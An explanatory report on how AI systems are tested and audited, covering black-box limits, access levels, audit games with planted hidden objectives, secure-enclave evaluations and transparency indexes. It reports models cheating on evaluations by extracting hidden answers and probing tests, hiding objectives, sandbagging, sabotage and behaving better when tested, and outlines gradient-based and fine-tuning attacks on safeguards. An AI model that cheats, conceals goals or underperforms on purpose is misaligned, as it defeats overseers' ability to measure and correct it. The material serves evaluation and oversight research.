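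Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also search a model's activations for rare failures, so far only in small models. They found that the best method for estimating the failure rate depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Methods that tend to overestimate the rate do better when underestimates are penalized more. A safety regulator would probably want such a method, while a company trying to release a product might prefer one that tends to underestimate the rate.

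### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of inputs the system will receive in use. Tests that repeat 100 questions 100 times each are not independent. If failure depends mainly on the question, these 10,000 tests amount to only about 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3 per cent.

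Even a fair sample can miss failures on rare inputs. Suppose a medical chatbot always gives dangerous advice to people with a condition that affects one user in 5,000. There is about a 14 per cent chance that none of 10,000 randomly chosen test users has the condition. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, and the limit of 0.03 per cent on its overall failure rate would be correct, even though the failure rate for patients with the condition is 100 per cent.

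*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behaviour, then uses the statistics of extreme values to project how the risk will grow as people send many more queries than were tested. The forecast depends on future queries resembling past ones, so the researchers suggest building the test set from earlier usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real queries come in.

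Attackers deliberately break the assumption that prompts in use will resemble those in testing. If only one prompt in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it. But once someone posts that prompt online, thousands of people can copy it, and the failure rate then depends on how many do. Testers can search for such prompts as an attacker would, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* warns that this may turn up failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and miss others because the search covered the wrong prompts.

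Testing realistic attacks can also be expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a responsible test of whether models can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. An AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

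A test result also goes out of date when the system changes. UK AISI lists changes that may require new tests, including a significant model update, a new tool such as web search, a longer limit on input text, and a service that lets customers train the model further. Outsiders can make a model more capable by building better software around it, even if the developer changes nothing. A chatbot may change several times a year under the same name, whereas a drug company generally has to report changes to an approved medicine to regulators and get their approval in advance for major ones.

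Unlike a medicine in a trial, a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in use, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Chen, Ghersengorin and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that test designers should allow for strategic reasoning by the model.

### The critique of query-only audits

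*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The rule of three is consistent with this because it relies on such assumptions, but the paper argues that auditors can seldom justify them. A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

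A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model may have refused, or it may have written the instructions and a separate filter may have blocked them. The tester sees the same refusal either way. But if only the filter stopped the instructions, anyone who steals the model's weights could get them by running the model without the filter.

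Average results can mislead too. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, and half of each group have children. Among parents, it approves 40 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men. Among people without children, the figures are the other way round. An auditor who compares only the totals will find no discrimination. Testing parents separately would reveal the difference, but the auditor would have to think of that comparison first. A company that knows which comparisons the auditor will make can also adjust the system to pass them and leave the underlying bias in place.

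Black-box tests do little to help developers fix a model. With only the test results, a developer's main remedy is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may fix those examples without fixing the cause. Rerunning the same tests afterwards proves little, because the developer has fitted the model to them. The auditor needs new tests before using the rule of three again.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. They agree that black-box audits have blind spots, since such audits cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The disagreement is over how much more access an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit tailored to each system is hard to repeat across an industry. That justifies starting with standard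 tests, but not relying on them alone when a failure could be catastrophic. Companies also have an interest in how much access auditors get. Casper and colleagues point out that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, asserted without evidence that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example.

### What a test of the finished model misses

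Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer does not want while hiding its intentions or abilities. The final model could escape detection if it chose carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure for people to predict its behavior in other situations. A version saved earlier in training might have been less careful, or its reasoning might have been easier to follow.

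The developer's own repairs can also hide faults from outside testers. During training, staff notice bad behaviour, change the data or the rewards, and try again. Each change may be reasonable, but together they select for models that pass the developer's checks. Suppose each attempted repair has a 50 per cent chance of removing a fault, a 20 per cent chance of hiding it from the checks, and a 30 per cent chance of failing visibly. If the developer keeps trying until the model passes, the fault will remain hidden in two out of seven cases. An outsider who runs similar checks on the finished model will see a clean result in every case, and will not be able to tell from it how many repairs were attempted.

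Some of the remedies are still black-box testing. Outsiders could send the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer would run them on several saved versions of the model and return the results. Apollo Research thinks developers should start doing this now, and expects the tests to delay releases little because they can run alongside training. It says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training. It also intends to run such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion. Still, the argument about repeated repairs holds for ordinary faults as well as for scheming.

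Testing before release can also come too late to prevent harm, because companies first use new models internally, sometimes for months, to write code and do research. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm". *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, which Apollo Research published in September 2026, gives the example of a misaligned model that tampers with the training of its successor. According to the paper, tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, and no set of prompts can test whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use or how its staff respond to an alarm.

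### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, done with more access than black-box testers normally get. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, let METR read the raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire about key safety claims. METR still could not robustly measure what the model could do.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. This was difficult because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

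| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

How evaluators score cheating affects what a test measures. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's article *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

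METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied largely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but it depended partly on figures from the company whose model it was evaluating.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it was not fully independent in this one. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says this review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

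METR found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had found further incidents through internal monitoring and reported them to METR. This suggested that the company would probably notice worse misbehaviour. But METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid getting caught. A better test result could mean either a safer model or one better at hiding its misbehaviour, and METR considers it impossible to tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation without deep access to the company's internal systems.

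## What access to model internals and company records adds

METR had difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol partly because it could examine so little of the company's work. Casper and colleagues rank access to a model from queries alone up to a full copy of the weights. They treat access to a company's records separately, because an auditor can have either one without the other. They call this outside-the-box access, and it covers training data, source code, internal test results and details of how the company uses the model.

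### The access scale

| Access | What the auditor gets | Checks it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model | The model's internal computation |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, often the probabilities of possible next tokens | The above, and attacks guided by those numbers | Most experiments on the weights |
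| De facto white-box | Any experiment on the model, run on the company's servers | The above, and calculated attacks, interpretability tools and further training | A copy of the weights |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same experiments, with freedom to copy the model | How the company made the model and uses it |
| Outside-the-box | Records and technical help from staff | Checks of data, methods and decisions | Any experiment on the model, without one of the other kinds of access |

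Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. A black-box tester sees only the refusal, while a grey-box tester may also see that the refusal had a probability of 55 per cent and the start of a helpful answer 45 per cent. The grey-box tester can then try small changes to the wording of the request and keep those that make the helpful answer more likely.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how to change the input instead of guessing. The rule resembles the one for training:

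new x = old x + η · (∂H/∂x)

Here x is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, H is a score for how badly the model behaves, and η is again the size of the step. Training changes the weights to lower the error, whereas this attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise H. A tester with only queries can estimate the same slopes by altering one number at a time, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so each step would take about that many queries. Someone with the weights can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

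Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so attacks that use a language model's weights rely on approximations. These attacks can produce prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would almost never think of. Testers without the weights can still develop an attack on an openly available model and try it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

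An auditor can also alter the activations directly, which makes some faults, including backdoors, easier to find. If the model still behaves well, that gives stronger assurance than passing ordinary tests alone. A failure is harder to interpret, because real inputs might never produce those activations.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, reveals abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor who repeats this test learns what someone who stole the weights could do, or what a customer could do if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

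Records help auditors choose their tests. If records show that the people who rated a model's answers came from a narrow group, an auditor knows which biases to look for, and internal results show what the company has already tested. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records can also show how the company reacted to bad results. In the earlier example of a developer who repairs a model until it passes, only the records would show how many repairs it took.

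*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. A few government institutes had tried somewhat deeper access.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors of a real model can't count the faults they missed, because nobody has a complete list. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors avoided this problem by planting a fault in a language model. They trained it to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, none of which knew the objective, to find it.

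The planted objective was to exploit faults in the scoring system used for reinforcement learning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a version of the model built on Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. The faults were fictional, so an outside reviewer could not recognise the exploitation from the outputs alone. The researchers had also trained the model never to admit to the exploitation when asked directly.

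*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. An audit can therefore uncover an objective that a model conceals, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often audits succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 19 to 99 per cent. The teams also had different access, and there are too few results to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The same people could not repeat the audit because they now knew the answer.

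Researchers can restart an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the game in which a single AI agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a program for searching the training data were key to finding the objective, which is direct evidence that both internals and records can help. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not hold elsewhere.

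### A larger trial with AI auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3, covering 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model secretly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which worked better.

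The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts, which the target continues outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message, in varied settings from the helper | 53.2% |
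| The target continues answers that the helper has begun for it | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method for preventing confession. On models trained with the stronger method, these tools lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

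This result is evidence against the view that more access always makes an audit better. It was partly due to how the agent used its tools. One model's hidden fault was writing programs that only pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and missed the fault. Steering models towards honesty made them report misconduct they had not learned, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

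The result does not favour ordinary public access either, because the best tools need control over the raw text that a model receives, which a chat window does not give. The trial also left out the training data, which had been very useful to search in Anthropic's rerun. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that results vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour will also help with behaviour that arises by itself.

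Access to retraining helps more clearly when a model may be performing below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one group of evaluators five models, some of which another group had trained to underperform on certain tests. The evaluators classified one model correctly using queries and probes, and two once they could also train the models. The experiment is too small to give a detection rate. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every model that had been trained to underperform, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it could not reliably identify which were underperforming. Restoring the ability may still be enough for a regulator who mainly needs to know how dangerous a model could be.

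Concealment makes a large difference to how well audits work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This is encouraging for catching overt sabotage, but it doesn't show how well the methods would work on a model that hides its intentions.

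### How far the auditor trusts the company

Either a model or the company may deceive auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the auditors took on trust. The levels apply to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The table's estimates date from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain.

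| Level | Main access | What the auditor assumes about honesty | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal logs, decision records, interviews | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
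| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything, over several years | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | The company may use every opportunity to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

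For now, Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI to be audited at AAL-1 or above, and the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and the dates for both assumed that large investments would begin soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

At the higher levels, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company's overall safety. A company may submit its safest chatbot while its own staff use a riskier version with wider permissions, or it may protect its public service well but store the model weights carelessly. At AAL-2, auditors would interview staff to learn whether they follow the written rules, and would repeat some of the company's tests.

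At AAL-3, auditors would also check the company's account of how it used its computing power. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If its declared training runs and services used 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 may be idle time and repairs, or an undisclosed training run. If a company withholds information without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

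Naming the assumptions is the most useful part of the scheme because it lets readers judge how much to trust a clean result. But the assumptions also show how modest the recommended minimum is. An audit at AAL-1 cannot detect intentional concealment, and one at AAL-2 can miss a sophisticated fraud. Volkswagen's emissions cheat was both intentional and sophisticated, so an overseer worried about a similar cheat in AI would have to wait for higher levels, which were not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or hope to, including METR and Apollo Research. They would gain from a larger market for audits, so admitting that the best current audits prove so little goes against their interest.

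### Restricted interfaces and on-site rooms

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. A thief could copy the weights, records may contain trade secrets, and training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do nearly all their work without taking anything with them, and that employees may pose the greater risk, because competitors regularly recruit them.

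An auditor using a restricted interface sends an experiment to the company's servers and receives only the results. The auditor can first practise on a mock model or dataset with the same structure as the real one. The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software for this kind of access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the procedure: a researcher proposes a question, the owner approves it, and the researcher gets the answer without learning anything else about the system. This suits personal data well, since an auditor could count the records that contain medical details without reading any of them.

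A poorly designed interface can still leak the model's weights. Suppose it shows that a neuron has an activation of 2 and adds 0.6 to the next neuron. The auditor can divide 0.6 by 2 to get the weight, 0.3, and many such answers could reveal much of the network. The owner therefore has a reason to refuse some questions, but could also use it as an excuse to avoid embarrassing ones. Casper and colleagues suggest having someone adjudicate such disputes.

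OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI have tried the method on a language model's non-public training data, as OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes. Frontier AI companies have offered single functions of this kind, such as OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. In 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still an open research problem to build an interface that allows any white-box experiment while protecting the weights.

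Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the company, on its equipment. This gives them more freedom than an interface and less opportunity to carry anything away. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and companies planning a merger let small, separate teams read confidential files that their other staff may not see. On-site access needs no new technology, but without legal backing it is unclear whether a company can hold visitors to secrecy as firmly as its own employees. The nearest equivalent at frontier companies is the embedded assessor, who works inside the company under a negotiated contract.

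### Secure enclaves

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions that a company sees may end up in its training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. A secure enclave can run the test while hiding the questions from the company and the model from the evaluator.

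The enclave is a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software, and it signs the list of hashes. The evaluator and the model's owner each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on, before the evaluator sends in the questions and the owner sends in the weights.

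Each side also has to know that the other's code won't secretly send data out, though either may want to keep part of its own code hidden. OpenMined's solution lets them black out passages if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, which would allow adding two lists of numbers but not opening a network connection. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result.

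In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version of double-blind evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that OpenMined's pilot protected no real secrets, because it used public data and GPT-2, an old, openly available model. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test on a confidential Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own questions. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

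Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of the design. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts that nobody could check against the agreed list, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild some of the system software to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require.

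The pilot was also a black-box test. It protected the questions but gave the evaluators no information about the model's activations. The same arrangement could in principle run a probe or another interpretability tool if the owner approved the code.

Model size is another limit. The pilot used a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold them. Trask and colleagues have yet to extend the method to many connected machines. Encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

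### Proving which model ran

Signed fingerprints can also help show whether the model a company offers is the one an auditor approved. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a three-step protocol that would let users check this without seeing the weights, even when the system runs on a third party's computers. Commercial services already do part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a publicly verifiable policy specifying the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions.

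A matching fingerprint proves that the software is identical to the audited version, but not that the audit was sound. It also covers only the requests that go through the enclave, so a company could run a different model for other customers. Even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, and somebody then has to decide whether the old audit still applies.

Zero-knowledge proofs would rely less on chip manufacturers. They prove mathematically that a computation used a particular set of secret weights, without revealing the weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* lists them among the technologies OpenMined draws on, but the Gemini pilot used enclaves instead. For audits at AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest a cruder check that needs no special hardware. The auditor would build a statistical signature of the audited model's behaviour and compare it with that of the model the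 public uses. A mismatch would expose a substitution, but two models with matching signatures could still differ on inputs the auditor did not try.

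## What companies publish about their models

A hospital choosing a chatbot, or a journalist writing about one, relies mainly on documents its developer publishes. Most people who have to judge an AI system will never test it systematically, let alone examine its weights or the company's records.

### From datasheets to risk reports

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and co-authors proposed datasheets, which accompany a dataset and record its sources and collection methods. A year later Margaret Mitchell and co-authors proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A model card for COMPAS would have listed its error rates for African American and white defendants separately, a comparison ProPublica had to make itself.

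*Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) points out that none of the earlier documentation standards treats the test procedure as a separate item to disclose. A reader may therefore learn a model's score without learning enough to repeat the test.

Developers have adopted model cards unevenly. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), some cards describe the architecture, training data and test settings, while others on the same platform contain only a few short paragraphs. Developers also scatter information across white papers, code repositories and blog posts, and often fail to update it when they change the model.

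System cards cover both the model and the rest of the finished product, including its filters and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares 28 such documents. OpenAI reports in the card how Astra handles dangerous requests, how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and how it behaves as an agent. Some of the results are unfavourable, including those on monitorability.

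An outsider can learn from the card which risks OpenAI tested for and which faults it admits, but can verify little of this. For example, OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its own staff's use of its coding tool and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody outside the company has those tasks. Results are also hard to compare across models, because OpenAI drops tests that its models now pass almost perfectly and warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

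The card has a useful change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Thirteen days later, it corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

A safety framework is a policy in which a company states in advance which capabilities it would consider dangerous and how it would respond. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, so the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI reports that it paused work that did not yet comply. Outsiders can hold a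 company to such a promise, but the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them.

In a risk report, a company uses such evidence to argue for an overall judgement of how likely its models are to cause severe harm. Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which METR reviewed, is an example. Unlike a system card, which can just list results, a risk report must include an argument for why those results show that the risk is acceptable, and critics can challenge particular steps in that argument.

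### How the Transparency Index works

Even a careful reader of a 28,000-word card may not notice what the company has left out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities began in 2023, addresses this by using the same questions for every company. (Foundation models are large models that many products are built on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which is still the latest and covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3.

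The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Each indicator has a written standard. To earn the point for data size, for example, a company must give a figure for each type of data, such as 4 trillion tokens of text.

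In 2025 the team asked 23 developers to write a report answering every indicator, and seven agreed. The team compiled reports on six more from public documents because it considered them too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One developer said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

An AI agent also searched for information on the six companies that had not written reports. On average, it found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and it missed material that they had found for 8. The researchers were specialists who had worked for weeks, but they did not find everything the companies had published.

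Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, making 1,300 pairs of scores, and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, then sent every company its provisional results. The companies' corrections and additions raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average, so a company can raise its score substantially just by engaging with the team.

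### The 2025 results

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points, compared with an average of 58 in 2024. They fell into three clusters.

| Cluster | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 15 |

IBM's score is the highest in the Index's history. Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as size and languages, earning 15 per cent of the available points on average. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use their models, 26 per cent for computing power and 29 per cent for the models' impact. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, stated how much computing power they had used to train their models.

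The findings on testing matter most for oversight. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model. Seven disclosed risk thresholds of the kind found in safety frameworks. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Suppose 30 of 100 test questions were in the training data, and the model reproduces all 30 answers but gets only half of the other 70 right. The company would publish a score of 65 per cent, although the model scores only 50 per cent on new questions.

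Companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. Those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that Wan and colleagues class as consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about 23. A likely reason is that business customers take on some of a model's risks and have more use for details about it.

But all four business suppliers also wrote their own reports. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and those that didn't averaged 25. Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, close to Google, OpenAI and Meta, which also wrote their own reports. The gap between business and consumer suppliers therefore depends largely on the other three business suppliers.

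Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of the models that were scored, yet none scored above 32. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with enough information about its training data to meet the standard definition of open source.

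### Have companies become more secretive?

The averages don't fully support the headline of Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), because the team revised the indicators that year. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some standards also became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

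The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which the team scored for the first time, averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

Companies averaged 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), up from 37 in the first edition, which used the same 100 indicators. The team relied on public documents in 2023, but in 2024 it asked companies for reports. The companies used these to publish new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise.

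Individual companies' answers are better evidence of a decline. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. It published no technical report on Llama 4, its main model in 2025, though it had published one on Llama 2. The score of Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Its main model had changed from one with downloadable weights to a closed one. The company also did not write its own report in 2025, which probably lowered its score further.

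In 2025, some companies withheld facts they had disclosed in 2024. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

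Some companies improved despite the stricter standards. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72.

### One indicator worked through

The first indicator covers how a developer acquired its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces OpenAI's answer for o3, a sentence from the model's system card. OpenAI wrote that it had used "diverse datasets", including information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that its users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The scorers gave this answer a 0 because they could not tell exactly which methods OpenAI had used.

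The standard lists six methods and a seventh category for anything else. The table compares OpenAI's sentence with the information that earned IBM the point in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. The last column comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a form that EU law now requires.

| Method | OpenAI on o3 | IBM on its Granite models | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
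|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | Unclear | Yes | Yes, including Common Crawl |
| Crawling the web | Unclear | Yes | Yes, with a crawler called GPTBot |
| Data from the company's own products | Apparently, since it mentions users | No | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT |
| Licensed data | Unclear, since it mentions only partners | Yes | Unclear: OpenAI ticked "Other" |
| New data made by people | Yes | No | Yes |
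| Data generated by models | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, by models including GPT-5.6 |
| Anything else | Unclear, because the list is only of examples | No | Private datasets from unnamed third parties |

OpenAI could have earned the point without naming any websites or partners. In the scorers' two-sentence sample answer, an imaginary company states that it crawls the web, licenses data and generates data with models, but does not pay people to create data or use data from its other products. OpenAI had already described its crawler in another document, which earned it the point for a separate indicator on crawling.

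The summary for Astra would probably have scored 1, but Astra's system card is even vaguer than o3's. OpenAI states in the card only that it trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them. A form with specific questions therefore produced more information than a document whose contents OpenAI could choose.

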